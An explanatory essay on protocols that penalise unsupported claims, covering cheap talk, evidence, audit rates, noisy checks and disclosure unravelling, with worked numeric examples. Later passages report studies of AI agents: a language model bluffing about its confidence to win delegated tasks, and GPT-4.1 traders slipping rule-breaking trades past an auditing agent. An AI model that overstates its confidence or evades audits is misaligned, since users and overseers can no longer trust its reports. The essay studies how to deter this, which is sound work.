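# When honest, evidence-backed reporting is a best response: protocols that penalise unsupported claims

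## What does it mean for honest reporting to be a best response?

Many decisions depend on information that only an interested party has. A seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does, managers know more about a firm's prospects than investors do, and a lawyer knows which documents are in her client's files. The decision-maker can ask for proof and reward or punish the report. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, in work on signalling, disclosure, auditing and the design of rules. Researchers in AI safety have proposed similar payoff rules for debates in which AI systems argue before a judge.

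In one family of rules, an informed party, the reporter, makes claims to a deciding party, the judge. The rules reward the reporter for each claim the judge accepts and penalise her for each claim that turns out to lack adequate evidence. These rules are attractive because the judge only has to test whether a claim has support, which is often easier than finding out whether it is true. A claim counts as unsupported if the judge's check finds no adequate evidence for it. Such a claim may still be true, and a false claim may be backed by a respectable document.

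### The game between reporter and judge

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model. The reporter learns her type t, which is whatever she knows and the judge does not, such as her own ability or the quality of her goods. The judge starts with a prior, a probability for each possible type. The reporter sends a message s. The judge sees s but not t, and takes an action a. Each player i then receives a payoff u_i(t, s, a).

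The reporter's strategy specifies what she sends for each type she might be, and the judge's strategy specifies an action after each message. A strategy is a best response if it gives a player at least as high an expected payoff as any other, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Here, this means that the reporter sends only messages that maximise her expected payoff given the judge's strategy. It also means that the judge takes only actions that maximise its expected payoff given its beliefs after the message, and that those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the prior and the reporter's strategy.

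Whether honesty is a best response depends on how the judge behaves. If the judge accepts every claim, a reporter with bad goods does best to lie. A reporter facing a judge who ignores every claim gets the same payoff from any message, so honesty is a best response, but it is useless because it cannot affect the judge's decision.

A protocol is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a best response under it. The strength of this guarantee depends on who else is playing. Suppose there is one reporter and the judge has commitment, meaning the judge can announce a rule in advance and be held to it. The reporter then doesn't have to guess how anyone else will behave, so if honesty is her best response to the rule, it is also a dominant strategy, a best response whatever the others do.

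With several reporters, dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility can differ. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that each reporter does at least as well by telling the truth whatever the others say. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker, requiring only that the truth is best for each reporter on average, given her beliefs about the others' types, if the others are truthful too. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a small game that shows how weak this guarantee can be. Two reporters each privately hold a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, and each reports a number. Both get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and both get −1 if only one lies. Truth-telling by both is a strict equilibrium, since a reporter who deviates alone loses 1. Lying by both is a strict equilibrium for the same reason, so the judge may receive two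 false reports even though the protocol is Bayesian incentive compatible.

Whether honesty is a best response also depends on the reporter's beliefs about the others, because she averages over them when she compares truth with a lie. The same type can therefore prefer honesty under one prior and deviation under another, as Whitmeyer also shows. Payments can remove the bad equilibria in some settings. If each reporter cares only about her own type and the outcome, types are independent, and money adds to payoffs, a designer with no limit on payments can make truth-telling the only equilibrium. The designer does this with adjustments to the payments that average out to zero when everyone else is truthful. These assumptions are strong, and a judge who can only accept, reject and charge a fixed penalty cannot adjust payments this way.

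### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty and the reporter can make it whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. In the first version of an example in Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), a firm called Rayco wants to place Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other if her ability is high, and 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other if it is low. She can tell Rayco her ability. A false statement would put her in the job that gives her 0, so she has no reason to make one, and Rayco has no reason to doubt her.

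If the demanding job instead pays better, giving Sally 2 whatever her ability, she will say "my ability is high" whether or not it is true, so the statement carries no information. Rayco gets 1 from correctly placing her in the demanding job, 3 from correctly placing her in the undemanding one, and 0 from a mistake. If it thinks high and low ability are equally likely, the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5, so it ignores her claim and offers the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally then gets 0, even though she told the truth.

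If every type of reporter ranks the judge's possible actions in the same order, and two messages would lead to different actions, every type will send the message that leads to the action they prefer. Sobel concludes that, leaving aside indifferent types, the judge therefore takes the same action in equilibrium whatever the message. When the reporter's and judge's interests partly overlap, the reporter conveys some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the paper behind most later work on cheap talk, shows that the reporter then in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

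When the judge can only accept or reject and the reporter always wants acceptance, no equilibrium of the cheap-talk game is informative. If the judge has more options, some statements can still be informative. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are drawn independently from the range 0 to 1. The seller wants a sale but does not mind which good is sold, so the buyer can believe the statement "this one is the better of the two", which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Saying "both are excellent" would not help the seller.

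Many reporters want the same outcome whatever the facts are, so their words alone cannot convey the facts. In *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of the theory, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) give the examples of a lawyer who wants a ruling for her client, an entrepreneur who wants funding and an applicant who wants to be hired.

### Evidence as a restriction on messages

Evidence differs from cheap talk because a reporter can show it only in some states of the world. The usual way to model this is to give each type t its own set of available messages, M(t), whereas in cheap talk all types share the same set.

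Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, illustrates the idea with a pianist. Type p can play the piano and type n cannot. The possible messages are c, a classical piece, and r, random banging on the keys. Then

M(p) = {c, r} and M(n) = {r}.

Playing the piece proves that the reporter is of type p, because nobody else could play it. A reporter who can't play has no way to prove that she can't, because a good pianist could also bang on the keys. Similarly, someone with $20 can prove that she has at least $10 by putting $10 on the table, but she can't prove that she has no more money in another pocket.

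In general, a message m proves only that the reporter's type is one of those able to send it, the set {t : m ∈ M(t)}. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a house deed in my name proves only that I have owned a house or obtained a forged deed. How much a document supports a claim depends on who else could have produced it, so a judge who ignores the possibility of forgery will overestimate what the deed proves.

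Limits on time or attention narrow M(t) further. A pianist who plays both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece can prove that she plays either style, but not that she plays both.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that much of the theory makes one of two extreme assumptions, either that reporters can withhold information but cannot lie, or that they can lie freely at no direct cost. A protocol that penalises unsupported claims falls in between, because the reporter can say what she likes but must pay for claims she makes without evidence. This penalty is not quite the same as a cost of lying, since it depends on whether she has evidence.

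### A supplier and a certificate

Suppose a supplier can claim that a batch of goods is safe. It gains g = 10 if the judge accepts the claim, loses the penalty L if the judge checks and finds no laboratory certificate to support it, and gets 0 if it stays silent. For now, we assume that the judge always checks, never misreads the result, and accepts any claim that comes with a certificate.

A safe batch may have no certificate because nobody has tested it yet, and an unsafe batch may have one because the laboratory sampled the wrong crate. In both cases, the supplier knows whether the batch is safe.

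| The batch | Certificate? | Payoff from claiming "safe" | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Safe | No | −L | 0 |
| Unsafe | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Unsafe | No | −L | 0 |

The payoffs depend on the certificate column, not on whether the batch is safe. A supplier with a safe but untested batch faces the same choice as one with an unsafe, uncertified batch, and both do best to stay silent for any L above zero. A supplier whose unsafe batch passed the laboratory test receives 10 for a false claim.

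Some invented numbers give a sense of what the judge gets out of this. Of 100 batches, let 60 be safe and certified, 20 safe and uncertified, 5 unsafe and certified, and 15 unsafe and uncertified. With no check and no penalty, all 100 suppliers claim safety and 80 of the claims are true. With both in place, 65 suppliers make the claim and 60 of them are right, so accepted claims are true about 92% of the time instead of 80%. The price is 20 safe batches about which the judge hears nothing. How good the bargain is depends almost entirely on how closely certificates track safety, which no choice of L can change. (L will matter a great deal once the judge checks only some of the claims.)

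### The rivals of honesty

Honest, supported reporting means claiming only what is true and showing the relevant evidence one has. A reporter has three main alternatives to this.

The obvious alternative to honest reporting is lying, that is, making a claim the supplier knows to be false. The penalty L applies to a lie without a certificate, as with the unsafe, uncertified batch. It does not apply to a lie with a certificate, so raising L does not help there. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves the general point for contracts that rely on the insured party's reports about itself. If some false report is profitable and cannot be detected, no finite penalty makes truth-telling dominant. The contract's designer can improve the verification, remove the tempting report from the allowed options, or accept the problem.

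Withholding means not disclosing evidence that one holds. Suppose our supplier has a certificate from one laboratory and a report of contamination from another. It shows the certificate, withholds the report, and collects 10. The certificate supports its claim, so the check triggers no penalty. A penalty on unsupported claims never applies directly to withholding, because an undisclosed document is not a claim.

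In the persuasion-only strategy, the reporter tries to sway the judge with statements that have no checkable support. "We have been in this business for forty years and our own children eat this food" does not state that the batch is safe, but the supplier hopes the judge will conclude that it is. If the judge counts the remark as a claim of safety, it fails the check and the supplier incurs the penalty L. If the judge treats it as background but still lets it affect the decision, the supplier gets the benefit of a safety claim without the penalty.

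### Why silence has to be an option

Staying silent lets the supplier with a safe, uncertified batch get 0 without telling the judge anything untrue. Suppose instead that every supplier had to declare its batch "safe" or "unsafe", and that the judge took "unsafe" at face value and paid 0 for it. This supplier would lose L by truthfully declaring "safe" and get 0 by falsely declaring "unsafe". The false declaration would be its best response, even though the rule is meant to discourage false statements.

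Because silence scores 0, honest reporting must also have an expected score of at least 0. If a truthful reporter expects to lose by speaking, for example because the check sometimes misses good evidence, she will stay silent, and the judge will lose the reports it most needs. Economists call the requirement that participants do at least as well by taking part as by staying out "individual rationality". *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) builds this requirement into a scheme that pays one agent by comparing her report with another's. An agent who investigates and reports truthfully must expect at least 0, and one who doesn't investigate must not expect a gain. In the worked example, assuming the other agent is honest, the truthful agent expects 0.54, the lazy one 0 and the liar −0.74.

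The payoff from silence depends partly on what the judge infers from it, as well as on the rule. Farrell and Rabin also describe a game in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She gets 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if it hires her as a manager who picks the task herself. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her and gets 2. This equilibrium requires Rayco to interpret anything she might say, including "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin reasonably find that absurd. If Rayco can recognise a refusal, Sally refuses and gets the manager's job. The supplier's payoff of 0 for silence likewise depends partly on an assumption about the judge, and a judge who takes silence as bad news can lower it.

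## How large must the penalty be before a false claim stops paying?

If the judge checks every claim and never misreads the result, any penalty L above zero stops a supplier without a certificate from claiming that its batch is safe. But few judges can check everything. A tax authority examines only a small share of returns, and a benefits agency can verify only some of its applicants' savings. When some claims go unchecked, a small L may not deter the supplier, and if checks can go wrong, L can also be too large.

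### A perfect check made some of the time

Suppose the judge checks each claim with probability p and accepts the claims it does not check. A supplier with an unsafe, uncertified batch gains g if no check happens and loses L if one does, so it expects (1 − p)g − pL from claiming safety. Silence pays 0. Lying therefore stops paying when

L ≥ g(1 − p)/p.

If a false claim gains g = 10 when it goes unchecked, the penalty L must be at least 10 if the judge checks half the claims, 90 if it checks one in ten, and 990 if it checks one in a hundred. Equivalently, for a given penalty L, the judge must check claims at a rate p ≥ g/(g + L).

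The formula assumes that a supplier who fails the check never gets the 10. If the judge has already paid and cannot recover the money, the threshold rises to g/p, which is 100 instead of 90 when the judge checks one claim in ten. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses this second kind of penalty, which includes any repayment, and gives two real examples. Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay the toll and a fee of up to $100, and China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times the turnover of the illicit sale. Under the paper's formula, a driver facing the full fee has no reason to dodge a $5 toll if the state catches at least one evader in 21. A fine of five times turnover deters an exporter if the chance of detection is at least one in five, however large the shipment.

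When the penalty is exactly at the threshold, the reporter is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume that indifferent reporters do whatever is worst for the judge. The judge may also underestimate g, the gain from an undetected lie. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) addresses this second problem by setting the audit rate so that telling the truth is better for the reporter than lying by a fixed margin. Telling the truth remains better as long as the real gain exceeds the estimate by less than that margin.

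Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, write the same condition for language-model agents and include the effort of composing a report. If a convincing lie takes more work than an honest report, the judge can check a little less often. (Their printed inequality gives this difference in effort the opposite sign, but their payoff formulas imply the version given here.) They then had a GPT-4.1 trader agent propose trades to a GPT-4.1 risk manager agent, which audited 30% of the proposals.

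The share of approved trades that broke the rules was 0.2% with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, 0.4% with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, and zero with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4. This order matches the formula's prediction, since a 30% audit rate is too low in the first two cases and high enough in the third. But the differences are tiny, and in the main comparison bad approvals stayed below 1% even when the risk manager audited nothing, so it is hard to attribute the result to the penalty.

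### Checks that err

Now let the judge check every claim but sometimes get the answer wrong. A claim with genuine support passes with probability s_T, and a false claim without it passes with probability s_F. (A false claim with a genuine certificate passes as often as a true one, because the check looks only at support.) The honest reporter expects s_T·g − (1 − s_T)L, and the liar expects s_F·g − (1 − s_F)L. The protocol works only if the honest reporter's figure is at least 0 and the liar's is at most 0, which means

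s_F/(1 − s_F) ≤ L/g ≤ s_T/(1 − s_T).

The penalty L must be large enough to deter false claims but small enough that honest reporters still have a reason to speak. With g = 10, a fairly accurate check with s_T = 0.95 and s_F = 0.20 allows any L from 2.5 to 190, while a poor check with s_T = 0.60 and s_F = 0.50 allows only 10 to 15. If false claims pass as often as supported ones, no L meets both conditions.

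If the penalty is above the window, honest reporters stop making claims. With the accurate check and L = 200, a supplier with a safe, certified batch expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5 from reporting it, so it does better to say nothing. Liars stay silent too, so the judge learns nothing. Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never hurts the judge in their model, where audits never err. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes a "Huge-Penalty" rule that checks almost nobody and punishes any mismatch enormously. The rule works when checks are perfect, but when they are noisy, honest reporters sometimes fail them, and the punishment can make honesty a losing choice.

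If the judge checks only some claims and the checks also err, the bounds on L depend on d, each reporter's overall chance of a penalty. For the liar, d is p(1 − s_F), and L must be at least g(1 − d)/d. For the honest reporter, d is p(1 − s_T), and L must be at most g(1 − d)/d. The table applies these bounds to both checks with g = 10.

| Check | Share of claims checked | Smallest L that deters lies | Largest L at which honest reporters speak | Honest reporter's expected payoff at the smallest L |
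|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (0.95, 0.20) | All | 2.5 | 190 | 9.375 |
| Accurate (0.95, 0.20) | One in ten | 115 | 1,990 | 9.375 |
| Poor (0.60, 0.50) | All | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Poor (0.60, 0.50) | One in ten | 190 | 240 | 2 |

The last column does not change with the checking rate, so a judge who checks a tenth as often and raises L to match leaves honest reporters equally well off on average, but exposes them to more risk. With the accurate check, an honest supplier faces a penalty of 2.5 once in 20 claims if the judge checks every claim, and a penalty of 115 once in 200 claims if the judge checks one in ten. A small supplier might not survive a penalty of 115.

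True claims without documents fare worse, because a check that looks only for a certificate treats them the same as lies. The judge can do better if the check also detects other signs of safety, as an inspector might by opening a crate. Suppose the accurate check passes half of the true but undocumented claims. Suppliers will then make these claims as long as L is no more than 10. A penalty of 5 therefore deters lies without deterring these claims. A penalty of 100 is still well inside the window but deters both, which is a good reason to set L near the bottom of the window.

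### How sure should a reporter be before she speaks?

A reporter often does not know whether her claim will pass. She may hold a certificate but suspect that the judge will find the laboratory's method out of date. If she thinks the claim will pass with probability q, she expects qg − (1 − q)L from making it, so she should speak when

q ≥ L/(g + L).

If L equals g, she should speak when she is at least 50% sure of passing. If L is three times g, she needs to be 75% sure, and if it is nine times g, 90%. The judge can therefore control how cautious reporters are through the ratio of L to g, and some proposals for scoring language models set a confidence target in the same way. The window for L is equivalent to requiring that this confidence threshold, L/(g + L), lie between s_F and s_T.

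The threshold applies to the reporter's confidence that she will pass the check, which can differ greatly from her confidence that the claim is true. A supplier who is 99% sure that its batch is safe, but only 60% sure that its paperwork will satisfy the judge, should stay silent whenever L is above 15. A supplier with an unsafe batch and an excellent certificate may be 95% sure of passing, and should claim the batch is safe if it cares only about the payoff. The threshold also assumes that silence has a payoff of 0, so a penalty for silence would lower it.

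### What the reporter can afford to lose

If checks are rare, the penalty must be large, and a reporter may be unable to pay it. If a supplier has only 40 to lose, raising L above 40 adds no deterrence, so with g = 10 the judge has to check at least 20% of claims, however large the official penalty is. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* therefore makes its result conditional on fines that the authority can enforce and collect.

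The economics of costly checks began with loans. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a project whose return only the borrower sees unless someone pays to verify it. Without verification, the repayment must be the same whatever she reports, because otherwise she would always report the return with the smallest repayment. If the contract must either always or never verify a given report, the best contract therefore resembles ordinary debt. She repays a fixed sum if the project does well, and declares bankruptcy and is audited if it does badly.

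Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than certain ones. In his example there are two possible returns, and only a report of the lower one needs auditing, since a borrower gains nothing by overstating her return. If every low report is audited, a borrower who falsely reports the low return loses everything, so she strictly prefers the truth. The lender can therefore lower the probability of an audit a little without tempting her to lie, and both can share the saving. How far the probability can fall depends on how much the borrower can lose. If there is no limit to how bad her worst outcome can be, the probability can be as close to zero as the parties like, but it can't be zero, because then nothing would deter her from lying.

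*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) reviews some of the later work that widened the problem. Border and Sobel (1987) chose payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth. Ben-Porath and others (2014) found the best rule for a judge who must allocate something without using money.

Meir and colleagues ask what a judge should do when the largest possible penalty is small. In their main example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher can call students in to repeat the exam, and can give a cheat a grade no lower than −ξ. She gives every student at least a floor grade γ, and re-examines a student who reports a score r above γ with probability

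(r − γ)/(r + ξ).

A lying student then expects exactly γ, which he could have had without lying. If γ is 0, the formula reduces to g/(g + L), where the gain g is the reported score and the penalty L is ξ. Meir and colleagues prove that if truth must always be a best response and honest students must never lose marks, no rule can produce both fewer re-examinations and less over-grading than this family of rules.

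If ξ is 0, the worst the teacher can do is withhold the grade. Without a floor, she would then have to re-examine everyone who reports a positive score. A floor reduces the number of re-examinations because a weak student gains less by lying. On the distribution of American SAT scores, the teacher could re-examine 20% of students and over-grade by less than 5% on average. In a similar tax-bracket example, where cheats forfeit their whole income, the authority could tax everyone correctly by auditing 30% of the population. If it capped the top rate at 25%, it could audit 14.6% and lose a little revenue.

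A judge can therefore deter false claims by lowering g as well as by raising L. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) applies this to a bankrupt estate whose creditors may exaggerate what it owes them. Suppose the estate is worth 100 and two creditors have true claims of 60 each. If the court divides the estate in proportion to claims, each gets 50, and a creditor who doubles his claim gets about 67. If he would forfeit everything on being caught, the court has to audit a quarter of such claims to deter him. Under constrained equal awards, each creditor gets the same amount, or his full claim if that is smaller. Both creditors here get 50 whether or not one of them exaggerates, so the court need not audit. A creditor with a small claim can still profit by inflating it, but in a model with two possible claim sizes and perfect audits, the rule leaves the smallest gain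 from exaggeration and needs the fewest audits.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find a similar combination for a judge who can audit only a fixed number of claimants. The judge's best rule combines targeted random audits with allocations that depart from the judge's own ideal, to keep claimants honest.

The judge can also reward honesty. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) shows that, under very general conditions, a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds truthful. The reward raises the payoff from telling the truth, so it can partly replace a penalty. It helps most when a person tempted to lie could instead make an honest report that might be audited. A supplier with an unsafe batch can be honest only by making no claim, and a judge who checks only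 claims never rewards that silence.

### Penalties that grow with the size of the lie

Many claims can be exaggerated by a little or a lot. Under a fixed penalty, a supplier who overstates purity by one point is fined the same as one who overstates it by 40, so the penalty may deter the small lie but leave the large one profitable. Scaling the penalty to the size of the lie may solve this, depending on how it scales.

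Suppose the judge pays 1 for each point of purity claimed, on a scale that ends at 100, and a lie costs the supplier 0.05 times the square of the exaggeration. The first point of exaggeration earns 1 and costs 0.05. Each further point costs more than the last, and the supplier stops at ten, beyond which exaggerating would cost more than it earns. Every supplier with a purity of up to 90 therefore adds ten points, and every supplier above 90 claims 100. A judge who knows this can subtract ten from any claim below 100 to find the true purity, but can't tell a purity of 92 from one of 99.

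Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that, even when the judge fully allows for exaggeration, the reporter almost always claims to be a higher type than she would if the judge knew the truth, and some of the best types send the same top message however strong the cost of lying is. In the purity example, a stronger cost reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, because the cost barely rises at first as the supplier moves away from the truth, so a small exaggeration is always profitable. A penalty of 1.2 per point would make the truth a best response, because each point of exaggeration would then cost more than it earned. If the judge caught only a fraction p of exaggerations and could not recover its payments, the penalty would have to be at least 1/p per point.

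Graded penalties are also useful when checks are noisy. A student who repeats an exam may have a bad day, and a teacher who punishes every mismatch will punish honest students. Meir and colleagues give a rule that avoids this. The teacher re-examines a student who reports r with probability r. If she does not re-examine him, his grade is r + 1/4. If she does and he scores s, his grade is 2s − 3/4. A student whose average performance is t then expects

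1/4 + 2rt − r²,

which is largest when r = t. For a student with t = 0.6, an honest report is worth 0.61 and a report of 0.9 is worth 0.52. Good and bad days cancel because the grade rises in a straight line with s. The rule is generous and laborious, however. If ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher re-examines half the students and over-grades by 1/12 on average.

Some lies require false evidence, which costs the reporter something to produce before any check. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) design rules for this case. Their examples include families who submit fake addresses to get their children into good schools, and doctors who escalate treatment to move patients up organ waiting lists. If a forgery costs c and always passes the check, the reporter never incurs L, and lying is unprofitable only when c is at least g. To deter lying when c is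 below g, the judge has to demand documents that are harder to fake, or offer less for them. The judge may even do best to tolerate some faking, since Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best rule can ask reporters for falsified scores.

### Why the judge must be bound to check

All the thresholds so far assume that the judge checks as often as it said it would. Suppose instead that it decides separately for each claim whether to check, that a check costs it 1, and that accepting a false claim costs it 20. Checks are again perfect, and true claims are valuable enough that the judge does not reject everything. If all reporters are honest, the judge gains nothing by checking, so it stops. Once it stops, every supplier with an unsafe batch claims safety, and checking is worthwhile again.

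Game theorists call this an inspection game. If there are enough potential liars, its only equilibrium is mixed, in which the judge checks some claims at random and some of the suppliers with unsafe batches lie. The judge randomises only if the cost of a check, 1, equals the expected loss from skipping it. If a share φ of claims is false, that loss is 20φ, so φ must be 5%. The suppliers randomise only if lying and staying silent have the same expected payoff, which requires the judge to check a share p = g/(g + L) of claims. The penalty L appears only in this second condition, so raising it from 10 to 90 cuts the share of claims checked from 50% to 10%, but 5% of claims are still false.

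Suppose 76 of 100 suppliers have safe, certified batches and the other 24 have unsafe, uncertified ones. In equilibrium, four of the 24 lie on average, so the judge hears an average of 80 claims per round. Raising the penalty L doesn't change the average number of lies, but it reduces how many the judge catches. At L = 10 the judge catches an average of two per round. At L = 90 it catches an average of fewer than one lie every two rounds, so it accepts more false claims under the larger penalty.

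A judge who can commit to a checking rate does much better. With L = 90, it announces that it will check slightly more than 10% of claims, loses about 0.1 per claim on checks, and hears no lies. Without commitment, the judge loses 1 per claim, through checks or accepted false claims, whatever L is. A larger penalty therefore helps only a judge who can commit.

These numbers assume that the judge does not keep the penalty and that there are enough potential liars. If the judge does keep the penalty, checking a false claim saves 20 and earns L, so φ = 1/(20 + L), and at L = 20 only 2.5% of claims are false. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in its model of benefit fraud, where the highest probability of misreporting falls as the fine rises from $100 to $1,000 and as audits become cheaper. One possible explanation is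 that the auditor gains from fines, but such an auditor also has a reason to rule that supported claims are unsupported. If there are too few potential liars, such as only three suppliers in 100 with unsafe batches, checking is never worth its cost, and all three lie.

Related problems arise with loans and taxes. Hvide and Leite, in *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, revisit Townsend's loan but assume the contract cannot oblige the lender to audit. Some borrowers then default strategically, and the lender is lenient with them. Di Porto fits an audit game to Italian tax data and estimates what the authorities lose by leaving enforcement decentralised instead of committing to a policy.

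An authority that cannot commit itself to checking claims may be able to hire someone who will check them. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as under full commitment by handing tax audits to a manager and paying her according to publicly visible totals. It cannot do as well by keeping control of the audits and committing itself to the same totals. Delegation helps because the manager's pay can make an audit worthwhile to her when it is no longer worthwhile to the government.

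### Lost future business as the only penalty

Some judges cannot fine a reporter who bluffs and can only stop dealing with her. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this case with an AI agent as the reporter and its user as the judge. Before each task, the agent learns whether it will probably succeed (an easy task) or probably fail (a hard one), and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays a fee to hand the task over or does it herself at a higher cost. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The user does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest or strategic, and she sees how well it performs only on the tasks she hands over.

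Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and find that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. Bluffing would then carry no penalty, so a strategic agent would bluff. Lost business can deter bluffing only if the user already suspects that some agents are bluffing.

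How much the risk of losing reputation deters bluffing depends on how fragile the agent's reputation is. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end the user's trust, a bluff earns today's fee but loses tomorrow's if the task fails. Suppose hard tasks fail 80% of the time. The agent then bluffs on all of them if it values today's fee at more than 0.8 times tomorrow's.

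An agent more patient than that bluffs on only some of them, at a rate that depends on what the user believes about its honesty and ability. Within this range, making the agent still more patient leads the user to forgive failures more often but does not reduce the bluffing, much as the uncommitted judge checks less often when L rises. With the same failure rate, the user forgives half of the failures if today's fee weighs 0.4 times as much as tomorrow's, and three-quarters if it weighs 0.2 times as much.

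The agent bluffs more often when the user trusts it more, because a more trusting user is more likely to blame a failure on bad luck. The agent can also have a reason to understate its confidence, since the user learns nothing about a task she keeps for herself. In equilibrium, it understates its confidence only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts that it should always bluff. The model seems not to have bluffed more because it underestimated the chance that the user would accept a confident report. Its estimate averaged 68% when she was certain to accept.

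On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, it was overconfident even when asked directly, and the game's incentives doubled the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Arghal and colleagues applied the reporting behaviour from the first experiment to the two-round game and estimate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she were sceptical of the reports, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because they no longer contain the information she needs.

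## When does withholding evidence stop paying?

A penalty on unsupported claims, however large, gives the supplier no reason to show its hidden contamination report. The supplier's choice can change only if the judge infers something bad from the missing report or the protocol penalises the supplier for withholding it. Economists have mostly studied the judge's inference, which requires no administration and can sometimes bring out all the evidence.

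### How silence comes to mean the worst

The main result, known as unravelling, goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose every reporter can prove her quality or stay silent, nobody can forge proof, and the judge pays each reporter an amount equal to its estimate of her quality.

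In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 show their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 show their grades too. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.225, and the process stops only when their average reaches 2.0.

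We can also see this without going through the steps. Suppose that in equilibrium the judge values a silent reporter at P. Every reporter with a quality above P discloses it, so the silent ones have qualities of P or less, and their average is below P unless P is the lowest possible quality. With any higher P, the judge would be overvaluing silent reporters, so P must be the lowest possible quality.

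A judge has sceptical beliefs if it assumes the worst quality consistent with whatever evidence the reporter shows. A reporter facing such a judge does best to prove everything, so the judge's assumption is correct. The judge doesn't have to announce a rule or impose a penalty. Lipman shows that an equilibrium of this kind exists for a wide range of payoffs if reporters can prove any true fact, though there may be other equilibria.

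The argument holds only if every reporter has evidence that she can show without expense or effort, the judge assumes the worst when she stays silent, and she gains whenever the judge's opinion of her improves. Each of these conditions often fails.

The evidence must also be able to prove the quality that the judge rewards. Someone who can show her money will show all of it to a judge who rewards wealth, so unravelling works. The same evidence is useless if she is applying for a benefit meant for the poor, because a rich applicant can leave money at home and appear poor.

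### Reporters who have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager has evidence only with probability q, and a manager without any cannot prove that she has none. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something.

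Suppose our suppliers' batches vary in quality, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge pays each supplier its estimate of the quality. A supplier has a laboratory report showing the exact quality with probability q, whatever that quality is. If silence is worth v*, suppliers with reports above v* show them and the others hide theirs. The silent group then contains suppliers without a report, whose quality averages 1/2, and suppliers hiding one, whose quality averages v*/2. The value of silence must equal the average over the whole group:

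v* = [(1 − q)/2 + q(v*)²/2] / [(1 − q) + qv*].

With q = 1/2, this simplifies to (v*)² + 2v* − 1 = 0, so v* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of 100 suppliers, 50 have no report, 29 show one and 21 hide one. The 21 who hide a report have an average quality of 0.21 but receive 0.41 each. The 50 with no report have done nothing dishonest, but they also receive 0.41 each for an average quality of 0.5, and together they lose as much as the 21 gain by hiding.

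Withholding declines slowly as more suppliers have reports. For any q below 1, the value of silence is √(1 − q)/(1 + √(1 − q)), which is 0.33 if three-quarters of suppliers have reports and 0.09 if 99% do. Even at 99%, the worst 9% of suppliers with reports withhold them and pass as suppliers who have none.

Witnesses create the same difficulty when they say they don't know or can't remember. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, the former US attorney general, whose motives as a witness were still unclear about ten years later. If the listener is unsure both of the facts and of whether the witness knows them, the listener can no longer infer the worst from silence, and unravelling fails.

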